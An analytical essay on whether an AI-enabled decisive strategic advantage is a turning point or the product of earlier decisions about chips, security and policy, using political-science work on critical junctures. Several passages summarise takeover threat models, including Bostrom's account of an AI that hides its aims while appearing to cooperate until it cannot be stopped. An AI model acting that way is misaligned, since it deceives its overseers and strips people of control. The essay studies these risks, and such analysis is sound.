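# Is Gaining a Decisive Strategic Advantage Through AI the Turning Point, or the Result of Earlier Decisions?

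## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals so large that its holder could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might happen if people built AI systems far more capable than themselves at almost every mental task. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) quotes his definition, in which the holder has "technological and other advantages" great enough to achieve "complete world domination". The holder might be a state, a company, a small group inside either, or an AI system that acts for itself.

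The idea has since moved from philosophy into policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) connect such proposals to a belief that the first country to build it could dominate all the others. They think this belief is dangerous whether or not it is true, because states that hold it may race, cut corners on safety or go to war.

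Bostrom's definition includes "other" advantages besides technological ones. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes the advantage simply as a technology, but technology rarely wins by itself. In 2014 an online reading group discussed Bostrom's chapter on the subject under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*. One member offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, since a few hundred men had twice defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had carried diseases to which they were immune, taken leaders hostage, and recruited many local rebels. Superior weapons alone therefore do not explain the conquest, but the Spaniards may still have had a decisive advantage, because immunity and skill at recruiting allies are advantages too. However, their advantage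 was over two empires, which is far short of an advantage over the world.

Dominating a rival is also harder than destroying it, a distinction that appears in *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A nuclear power can destroy a rival's cities and still be unable to rule it, because the rival can strike back. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* explains that deterrence needs a rival leadership willing and able to order retaliation, weapons that survive to carry out the order, and damage that the attacker would mind suffering. A perfect strike on silos and submarines would remove the weapons, and a leak-proof missile shield would prevent the damage. An actor that cannot remove any of these conditions does not have a decisive strategic advantage, however good its AI may be.

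Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what rivals have. A ruler in the year 1000 with machine guns, and factories to keep them in ammunition, could have defeated any army of that century. A ruler with the same guns today could not be sure of beating a neighbour, because the neighbour has them too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a very advanced AI system might likewise be decisive against competitors who have only current AI, but not against competitors whose systems are slightly behind it. The advantage therefore depends on the lead, which is how far one actor is ahead of the next. Analysts measure the lead either in months of progress or as a ratio of capability. A three-month lead is a small gap in capability when systems improve slowly, but may be an enormous one when they improve fast.

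### The singleton

Nine years before the book, Bostrom described the condition that a decisive advantage might produce. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

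A singleton need not be a tyranny, or even a government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. All of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent states fails to solve. The risk is that everyone depends on a single regime, with no rival states to overtake it or take in its emigrants if it governs badly.

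A decisive strategic advantage is power that one actor has over others at a given time, whereas a singleton is a way of organising the world. Either can exist without the other. An actor with the advantage may choose not to dominate anyone, and then no singleton forms. A singleton could also form without a dominant actor, if every advanced culture came to accept much the same values, or if a moral code that rewards its followers spread until everyone found it worth adopting. Bostrom thinks an advantage can lead to a singleton, because an agency with a decisive technological lead could use its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. The agency would still have to decide to do this and then do a good deal of work to achieve it.

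### Five events, not one

The arrival of a decisive strategic advantage covers up to five events, which may be hours or years apart, though people often speak of it as a single moment. An actor gains the capability, learns that it has it, uses it, and makes the result last, or loses the capability because rivals catch up.

The capability exists as soon as an attempt at domination would succeed, whether or not anyone makes the attempt. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) defines AI systems as having a decisive advantage over humanity when they could kill or disempower all humans "if they try". He distinguishes cases where one AI agent could succeed alone from cases where several would have to coordinate. Pimpale prefers a stricter test that also requires a plausible political will to use the capability. On that test, a weapon that would kill 99% of humanity might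 give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it. The stricter test is probably better for predicting what will happen, but it has the awkward consequence that a change of government could create or abolish an advantage overnight with no change in anyone's technology. Asking what the holder of an advantage might choose to do requires separating ability from will, as Bostrom did.

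It is hard to know whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that current methods of assessing AI capabilities are imprecise and often far off. Two governments can therefore look at the same systems and disagree about which government is stronger. An actor might have a decisive advantage for months without noticing. It might also wrongly believe it has one, which would be worse, because the only conclusive test of a disarming strike is to launch it.

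A holder can use a decisive strategic advantage without going to war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a holder that forces all other AI programmes to stop, by threat or by attack. Whether a threat is enough depends on the kind of capability. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a holder can reveal and still use, from covert ones, such as a hidden drone swarm, which rivals could neutralise if they knew of them. A holder can therefore coerce rivals with a public capability without attacking, but benefits from a covert one only by striking. The holder also faces time pressure. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which uses the early atomic bomb as its model, a power that expects its rival to have the same weapon next year must either act now or give up its edge.

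A beaten rival can rebuild, so even using the advantage successfully settles little until the holder consolidates its position. The most extreme form of consolidation is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once it had formed, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress internal challenges. That condition is demanding. Amadori and colleagues, who set out the case for dominance at length, add that a state could win an AI race and still fail to stay stable internally.

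A lead can also be lost before it is used to take control. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945, and knew it, but never used them to establish a world government, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Whether the monopoly was ever decisive in Bostrom's sense is open to dispute, but the history shows that a lead can come and go without producing a singleton. Some analysts expect the same with AI because they think espionage would soon carry the leader's secrets abroad. Wang has a similar doubt. He thinks Chinese laboratories could follow closely behind an American superintelligence, so the United States would no more keep a monopoly than it did with the bomb, unless the advantage were decisive at once. The opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) goes further and denies that AI has any single threshold that confers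 a decisive advantage. Wang's objection is about how long the capability lasts, so it would not apply to a holder who moved quickly enough. If the opinion piece is right, nobody gains the capability in the first place.

### Compute, intelligence explosion and takeoff

How much time separates these events depends largely on how fast AI improves, and three more terms belong to that subject.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Outsiders can come closer to counting it than any other part of AI, and governments can restrict its sale. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States.

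An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster with little human labour. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one again, until human ability was far behind. Rendall and colleagues present a modern version in which the cycle may run through better software, better chips, or the capacity to make chips in quantity. A shortage of compute or energy could hold it back, though Amadori and colleagues report the hope that AI would ease those limits too by speeding up chip design. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change much in the world. This is a stronger objection to the prospect of sudden economic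 and military power than to that of rapid progress inside a laboratory.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Pimpale calls it fast if it takes hours to weeks and slow if it takes months to years. Even a slow takeoff would be very quick compared with any earlier technology. In a fast takeoff, the first project to begin would soon be effectively decades ahead of its rivals, while in a slow one several projects could advance together with none far ahead. Pimpale expects a slow takeoff at most from today's language models, because each new model takes a long time to train.

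Sotala argues that a fast takeoff is sufficient for quickly acquiring a decisive advantage, but not necessary. An AI system needs some offensive capability that exceeds the defences against it, and a modest edge in one field, such as biological weapons, might be enough. It would also need the means to rebuild afterwards, since it would gain very little by wiping out the people who run its power stations if it could not replace them. A slow takeoff may also produce a wide gap if the leader's advantage helps it grow faster than its rivals.

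### Two views of when the future is decided

On one view, the long-term future is decided when some actor gains the advantage. Amadori and colleagues call the boldest version the dominance doctrine: the first actor to build superintelligence pulls irreversibly ahead in AI research, uses that lead to develop weapons that easily neutralise its opponents, and may then maintain an unassailable world order. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the best-known statement of the idea in American policy circles, predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. On this view, rivals can still catch up and several futures remain possible until one actor gains the advantage, after which that actor's choices bind everyone else. Rendall and colleagues describe the change as one from anarchy, in which states have no ruler above them, to hierarchy. Political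 scientists would call such a short, formative period a critical juncture.

The other view is that by the time anyone has a decisive advantage, the supply of chips, the leads of particular laboratories and government policies will already have determined who can hold it and much of what the holder will do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once made a commercial version of this argument to investors. Its pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The dominance doctrine gives this view some support. If even a small lead grows without limit once AI automates AI research, then the outcome is effectively decided by who is ahead when that begins, which depends on what happened in the years before.

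The disagreement matters because it affects when people who want to influence the outcome should act. If the advantage is the turning point, the most important work is preparing for it by settling who will have authority over the systems, which laws will bind them, and whether they will follow instructions. Some money and political capital should then stay in reserve. If the outcome is settled earlier, holding resources back wastes them, and the effort belongs now in chip exports, rules for laboratories, and agreements between states. *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), by Matt Chessen of RAND, compares seven strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each depends on unresolved assumptions, and that a government loses options by committing itself too early just as surely as by committing itself too late.

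## How to tell a turning point from the result of earlier events

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether particular wars, crises and reforms changed a country's course or only produced changes that earlier events had already made likely. Their research on critical junctures offers ways to test such claims. Most of these tests apply to a decisive strategic advantage, but they need some adaptation because these scholars usually study the past, and nobody has yet gained such an advantage through AI.

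### What makes a period a critical juncture

Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier built the framework that later writers have mostly refined or disputed. They compared how eight Latin American states first brought trade unions into politics, some by controlling workers and others by mobilising them. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) defines a critical juncture as a period of significant change that typically takes a distinct form in each country and is hypothesised to produce distinct legacies. Antecedent conditions are the conditions before the juncture, which serve as the baseline. A social cleavage or a crisis grows out of them and triggers the juncture, which leaves a legacy that lasts for some time and eventually ends.

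Collier and Munck (2017) insist in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* that a period without a lasting legacy does not qualify as a critical juncture. They also warn against confusing a juncture with the shock that sets it off. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the juncture, if there was one, was the period of major change in American law that followed. Even dramatic shocks sometimes lead to no juncture. The Great Depression, for example, did not directly contribute to the politics that Collier and Collier studied. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage might be a shock, and the juncture would then be the weeks or years afterwards in which the holder decides what to do.

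The legacy must also sustain itself. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe contrasted historical causes, which start a pattern that then keeps itself going, with constant causes, which produce the same result again every year. Collier and Munck give the example of frequent strikes by Latin American miners and oil workers. Their militancy might be a legacy of early labour policy, but it might also have a constant cause, since workers in isolated export zones tended to strike often anyway and those zones continued to exist. The same doubt could arise if one country dominated for fifty years after gaining an advantage through AI. The moment of advantage would explain much of that dominance if the country then imposed rules that held its rivals down, but very little if it simply made more and better chips than anyone else each year.

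James Mahoney sets a stricter condition for how such a sequence starts. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney 2000) reserves the term "path dependence" for sequences in which contingent events set off patterns that then unfold more or less deterministically. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes him as saying that events are contingent when prior historical conditions cannot explain them. Under a strict reading, the turning point would come before the advantage if earlier conditions explained both who gained it and what the holder did with it. Collier and Munck report that Thad Dunning would rather researchers investigate how contingent a period was than settle the question by definition. That seems right here, because defining the advantage as a moment of open choice assumes that it was the turning point.

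*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) gives the definition that best suits this question. A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which there is a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of ...". The period must be short compared with the process it starts, and the probability must be higher than it was before or will be afterwards. The comparison with earlier years is hard to pass, because even if the choices of whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage matter enormously, the choices of ministers and executives five years earlier may have mattered just as much.

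Capoccia and Kelemen also argue that a critical juncture need not end in change. If actors had a real chance to change things, considered it and decided against it, the period was still critical, and scholars who leave out such near misses bias their findings. Collier and Munck's rule would exclude many of these cases. The difference matters for any holder of a decisive strategic advantage that lets it lapse, as the United States may have done with its nuclear monopoly. Capoccia and Kelemen's version is better for studying what was open to choice, because it lets a choice count as critical whatever its result.

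A tipping point, in their terms, instead occurs when a cause that has built up over a long time passes a threshold and the outcome then changes quickly. The probability of that outcome has been rising steadily, so there is no short period in which actors have unusual influence. If a lead in AI grows at a steady pace until it is large enough to dominate the world, the day it becomes decisive is a tipping point. People might still stop it the day before, but they would have had comparable chances in other years.

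Scholars borrowed much of this vocabulary from economics, where path dependence often begins in accidents. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers pick a side of the road roughly at random, until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone joins it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in politics a few powerful people usually make the decisive choices. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard across much of Europe. A world in which one actor holds a decisive strategic advantage would be closer to Napoleon's Europe. The competition beforehand may be closer to Arthur's island, with thousands of investors, engineers and customers making small choices that together put someone in the lead.

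### Comparing an early event with a late one

The literature lacks a theory of causality, as *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* points out, so readers often cannot tell exactly what a scholar means by calling one event a critical juncture for another. Capoccia and Kelemen offer one way to be more precise when two scholars nominate different junctures for the same outcome. They compare how far each period raised the probability of the outcome and how long its effects ran relative to its own length. Their formula is:

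criticalness = (P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1) × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is the probability afterwards. T0 is the length of the juncture, and T1 is the time from its end to the outcome. The first part grows as the jump in probability gets larger and as the outcome gets closer to certain. The logarithm in the second part keeps very old events from scoring high just because they are old. If the juncture lasts longer than the process it starts, the score is negative and the period does not count as a turning point.

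Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision taken years before an outcome, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with one taken hours before, which raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula comes to about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, so the early decision can be more critical even though the late one came just before the event. They offer the formula as an aid to thinking and do not expect historians to calculate scores, since nobody can assign exact probabilities to such events.

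The time factor matters less for AI than for ordinary politics. Suppose, for illustration, that the order created by the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would last a thousand years. A half-year juncture would then have a time factor of ln(2000), or 7.6, and a ten-year juncture ln(100), or 4.6. Both are large because almost any period is short compared with a lock-in. Capoccia and Kelemen worry that the usual constraints on actors return over a long juncture, but they accept that a decade might count as a juncture for an outcome a century later. The moment of advantage therefore gains only modestly from being shorter than the decade before it, and the dispute depends mostly on which of the two changes the probabilities more.

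A step may also be necessary for an outcome without being the critical juncture. The treaties behind the European Union gradually became something close to a constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen trace this to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, which might easily have been left out, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. The article brought the court a steady flow of cases and gave it allies among national judges. In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national laws. These rulings were necessary for what followed, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that they were a critical juncture. The court had a lasting interest in making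 such rulings and many opportunities to do so, so if it had not made them then, it might well have made them later.

The same reasoning applies to a company that gains a decisive strategic advantage. If a rival with similar aims would otherwise have gained it a year later, the company's success changes the long-term future very little, even though events would have gone differently without it. Its success matters a great deal more if the rival would have built a very different world order.

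Identifying a turning point depends on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise and can easily become fantasy. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend keeping to options that were available and that the people in charge considered and narrowly rejected. They would also exclude counterfactuals in which cause and effect are so far apart in time that nobody could expect everything else to stay the same. Historians can often satisfy the first rule from archives, because governments record rejected options as well as chosen ones. No such archive exists for a future holder of a decisive strategic advantage, so analysts of AI have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the laws that would bind a possible holder, its published plans, and how it has behaved when it had less power.

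### Critical antecedents and the danger of endless regress

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009), an early version of an article Hillel Soifer published in 2012, distinguishes two kinds of causes. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints on actors. Productive conditions operate while the constraints are loose and make one case turn out differently from another. The period of loose constraints is a critical juncture if something reinforces the difference after the constraints return.

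A decisive strategic advantage fits the description of a permissive condition. It frees the holder from rivals who could otherwise stop it, but does not determine what the holder will do with that freedom. The productive conditions would include the holder's aims, the laws and officials that restrain it and, if the holder is an AI system, the goals it acquired in training. Most of these exist before the advantage does. Both views can therefore describe the same events correctly, one by pointing to the sudden freedom and the other to the older conditions that shape how the holder uses it.

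In their 2010 article *Informative Regress*, Dan Slater and Erica Simmons called such influential earlier conditions "critical antecedents." According to Collier and Munck, Slater and Simmons hold that these conditions affect both the options actors face during a juncture and the long-term results. They offered the idea as a counterweight to scholars who make contingency part of the definition of a juncture. In a good example from Collier and Collier's work, rural landowners kept firm control over peasants in some Latin American countries but were losing it in others. This difference corresponded substantially with how each government later dealt with the unions, although Collier and Collier do not claim that it determined the result.

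An early lead in chips would be a critical antecedent if it affected which lasting order came about, for example by making a democracy the likely holder of a decisive strategic advantage instead of a dictatorship. It would be background if it only brought the decisive strategic advantage forward by two years.

But earlier causes have causes of their own. Sebastián Mazzuca traces some of the conditions behind twentieth-century union politics in Latin America to how states fixed their borders in the nineteenth century, and the wars of independence came before that. Someone studying AI could likewise explain a laboratory's lead by its chips, the chips by factories in Taiwan, and the factories by decisions about industry made decades ago. There is no natural place to stop, so if we always credit the most distant cause, no event can count as a turning point.

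Requiring a critical juncture to leave a legacy partly solves this problem, according to a review of *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a book that Collier and Munck later edited under the same title as the 1991 chapter. A juncture is critical only if it leads to something that would not have happened without it. This excludes causes that were necessary for every possible outcome, since they cannot explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. The invention of the transistor made advanced AI possible, but it probably had little effect on whether a democracy or a dictatorship would end up with it.

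An early event can also start the sequence that leads to an outcome without having made that outcome probable. Collier and Munck mention an argument by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson that even if each step in a sequence is very likely to lead to the next, the whole sequence becomes unlikely as steps are added. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35.

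### Who, whether and what

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a period is critical only for something in particular. A few years may transform a country's party system but leave its form of government unchanged. "The outcome" of a race for advanced AI is too broad to treat as one thing, so it helps to ask three separate questions: who gains the advantage, whether the holder uses it, and what lasting order follows.

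Who gains the advantage, what they would do with it, and whether they use it may be settled at different times by different people. Control of compute might determine years ahead that the holder will be one of two companies in the same country, while leaving open what either would do. Or, if every plausible holder would build much the same order, the kind of future is settled early and the race determines only who builds it. Whether the holder uses the advantage may stay open longest, since a government can hesitate until the advantage is gone.

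Earlier events can settle one outcome while leaving another open. The historian Henry Ashby Turner studied the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, in a book that Capoccia and Kelemen treat as a model study of a critical juncture. Turner concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but that a military regime was, and that about a dozen men had the power to bring it about. On his account, the loss of German democracy has to be traced to events before January, but decisions made that month help explain why the Nazis in particular came to power. The period was also very short relative to its effects, since the regime that followed that month lasted twelve years.

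Residual choice, the range of lasting outcomes still open to decision at a given moment, also depends on the actor. The holder of the advantage may have a great deal of it when everyone else has already passed the point of no return, after which they can no longer significantly change the outcome. Gaining the advantage may therefore be a turning point for the holder even if, for the people who live under it, it was already determined by earlier events.

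### Measuring residual choice

Information theory provides a rough measure of how much remains unsettled. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is one half, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

In this invented example, two actors, A and B, are equally likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whichever does will use it. A would share power with the rest of the world with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.3. Before anyone knows who will lead, the probability of shared power is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6, which leaves about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether power will be shared. If A turns out to lead, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. If B leads, it is still 0.88 bits. The average is just over 0.67 bits, so learning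 who leads removes about 0.30 bits and leaves about 0.67 to be resolved at the moment of advantage.

In this example, the holder's identity accounts for about 30% of the original uncertainty, and the holder's actions account for about 70%. Two extreme cases show how much these shares depend on the invented numbers.

| Illustration | Chance that A shares power | Chance that B shares power | Uncertainty at the start (bits) | Removed by learning who leads | Left for the moment of advantage |
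|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fully fixes conduct | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Identity partly fixes conduct | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Identity has no bearing on conduct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

In the top row, the race determines the lasting order, and the advantage is only the means by which that result takes effect. In the bottom row, the race fully determines who holds the advantage but nothing that matters for the lasting order.

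The same arithmetic helps with the problem of regress. Suppose that A and B first compete for the supply of chips, that each is equally likely to win, and that the winner goes on to lead the AI race with probability 0.8. Learning who won the chips removes 0.10 bits of uncertainty about whether power will be shared. Learning later who leads the race removes another 0.20, for the same total of 0.30. An event one step further back, which predicts the winner of the chips with the same reliability of 0.8, removes less than 0.04 bits, which are already included in the 0.10. Each step back reduces the influence by about two thirds, so distant events cannot account for all of it unless the links between them are almost certain. If every link were certain, an observer who knew the first event would know the last, and those who think the outcome is settled early would be right.

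The same calculation can include whether the holder uses the advantage. If each actor has an even chance of letting it lapse, the possible results are shared power, domination and no new order. The total uncertainty rises to about 1.49 bits, and learning who leads still removes only 0.15 bits, or a tenth. The more things a holder might do for reasons unrelated to its identity, the less the result depends on who wins the race.

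### Where the measure fails

Residual choice concerns what an actor is able to do, so an actor can have it even when an observer's uncertainty, measured in bits, is close to zero. For example, everyone who knows an honest judge can predict that the judge will refuse a bribe, but the judge could take the money and decides not to.

This affects the top row of the table, where A is certain to share power. A's constitution and army might prevent its leaders from doing anything else, or the leaders might be free to choose and share power because they firmly believe in it. The measure gives zero in both cases. The difference may not matter much to an outsider who wants power to be shared, since either way the best time to act is before the race ends, by helping A win. It matters a great deal to A's leaders. If they reasoned that their conduct was already settled and so needed no thought, they would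 be mistaken, because their thinking is part of what settles it.

The measure can also overstate the role of choice, because a future that depends on a coin toss is as open as it can be even though nobody decides it. Some of the 0.67 bits might reflect an illness, a coup or a technical failure that nobody chose. Capoccia and Kelemen count both decisions and chance events as contingency. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, finds eight uses of the word, which he thinks make it too confusing to be useful.

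Different observers will also get different numbers. A board member who knows that A's leaders have privately agreed to share power is less uncertain than a foreign government that does not. Better intelligence would lower the foreign government's figure without any change in A. Hindsight has a similar effect on estimates about the past. Capoccia and Kelemen cite Turner's warning that explaining events by impersonal causes makes whatever happened look highly probable. A figure for residual choice is therefore meaningful only with its date and the information it is based on.

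Bits don't measure how much is at stake either. A 1% chance that a holder would kill everyone adds only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but most people would still regard the decision as the most important ever made. The choice of categories also matters. The example has only two, "shared" and "not shared", so it ignores differences between kinds of sharing, some of which could be as important as the difference between sharing and domination.

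For these reasons the measure needs a separate check on what the actors could do. Capoccia and Kelemen take two such checks from Turner's study. Turner first asked whether the men who decided Germany's fate in January 1933 had other options or were being steered by powerful interests. He concluded from previously unavailable documents that they were free to act on their own preferences. He then asked whether a different decision would have changed the result, and thought it would have, because the army could control public order, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote had been falling. Capoccia and Kelemen observe that if powerful interests had dictated the decisions, there would have been very little "critical" about that month, however uncertain its outcome seemed at the time.

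## The case that gaining the advantage is the turning point

Supporters of this view seldom set it out in steps. It usually appears as an assumption in arguments about whether to race for advanced AI. A complete version needs four premises:

1. AI can give one actor a decisive strategic advantage at a fairly definite time.
2. Until then, rivals can still reverse any result.
3. The holder of the advantage then has several very different options.
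4. What the holder chooses will persist.

If all four premises are true, the period after the advantage arrives is a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. Choices made then matter more than earlier ones, whose effects rivals could still undo, and more than later ones, which come after the holder has fixed the main features of the world. The holder could disarm its rivals, bargain with them, share power or do nothing, though its aims, laws and internal politics will affect how many of these options it really has. Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

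The original reasoning is in chapters 5 and 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where he compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. In past races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and satellites, the runner-up usually arrived within a few months or years. A takeoff that lasted only days or weeks would therefore probably end before the runner-up began its own, leaving the leader with no serious competitor. Bostrom then describes how an AI system acting for itself might exploit that position by improving itself, preparing in secret while appearing to cooperate, and revealing its aims only when people could no longer stop it. Sotala explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that the arrival of the advantage is so important because the system would then be in control with whatever values its makers had happened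 to give it, so they would have to get those values right the first time.

Aschenbrenner applied the idea to states in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares superintelligence with the weapons an American-led coalition used against Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks a few months might suffice if AI improved fast enough.

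He also argues that everyone would have a "limited window" before the leader's advantage became permanent, and that rivals would be strongly tempted to attack its data centres during that time. A democratic winner could offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if they accepted limits on dangerous weapons. A dictator who won could instead impose his will abroad and make his rule permanent at home with robotic police who would never join a revolt.

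The timing of the bargain is a problem for the view that the advantage itself is the turning point. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make the offer once it is clearly going to win, but before it has won. If rivals accept because they expect the United States to win, they will have agreed to the new order before anyone has a decisive advantage. The turning point would then be when the result became predictable.

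### Who holds the view now

Amadori and colleagues find this belief among people who disagree about how to act on it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they expect rivals to sabotage any state that gets close. The survey relies on public statements, so it can't be used to estimate how common the view is. It found that people who want democracies to win the race are generally not confident that they will, but present racing as the best available bet.

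President Trump gave a shorter version of this argument in September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he replied, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him. The slogan doesn't define winning, and he may have meant markets as much as armies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, rejects the idea of a finish line. He calls the contest an "infinite game", according to Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?*. If he is right, there is no definite moment when anybody wins.

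Amodei returned to the subject that month in an essay calling for slower AI development, where he claimed that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. Any defence of the first premise has to answer these questions.

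### Is a slightly better AI enough?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that an AI system at some level N would give its owner a decisive advantage over anyone at level N−1. Progress may be too continuous for that. The advantage might require something like level 30 against a rival at level 15, in which case no single model release would confer it. The leader would have to stay ahead through many levels, and the rival could raise the level the leader needs just by improving.

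Sotala's argument that a modest edge in one offensive field could be enough is a partial answer. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers usually exploit new technologies before defenders do, and that a defender has to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But Schneier adds that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. A small edge is therefore decisive only where one successful attack can do overwhelming harm, as an engineered plague might. In a war that depends on factories and ammunition, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are probably right that the gap would have to be large.

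A large lead is hard to keep because secrets leak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level means holding off a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. Most observers place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up at once, provided it had the skill and compute to run and improve it. Rivals can also learn a good deal without stealing anything, by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's model.

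Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this. He thinks China could easily steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories greatly improve their security, so his prediction of an American advantage depends on a reform that he says has not happened. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suspects that leading laboratories are close together today largely because researchers change jobs and carry secrets with them. He can imagine that ending if governments start treating AI research as a matter of national security. The objection from leaks is therefore strong against an advantage gained under present conditions, but weaker if a government takes charge of security early. Whether anyone gains a decisive advantage then depends in large part on those earlier decisions about security.

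### From better AI to military power

Even a secure lead in AI has to be turned into something that can defeat an enemy, and that takes time. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman discusses this delay in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, citing the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them. The atomic bomb was unusual because its effect was immediate and visible to everyone.

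In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon explains why turning AI's ideas into military power takes time. If an AI system had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to build the factories and production lines. An army would then have to work the drones into its operations, which takes thousands more decisions by people who disagree and keep information from one another. Fearon concludes that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, which might not be the country with the best AI.

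Aschenbrenner answers that AI would automate this work too. Once robots can do physical labour, robot factories can build more robot factories, and a country with a lead could produce billions of drones. He also thinks hacking might be enough to shut down an adversary's military without waiting for any of this. His reply is stronger for hacking than for factories, because a cyberweapon needs little beyond computers. But the effects of a cyberweapon are often temporary, and the attacker would need conventional or robotic forces to exploit them before the victim recovered.

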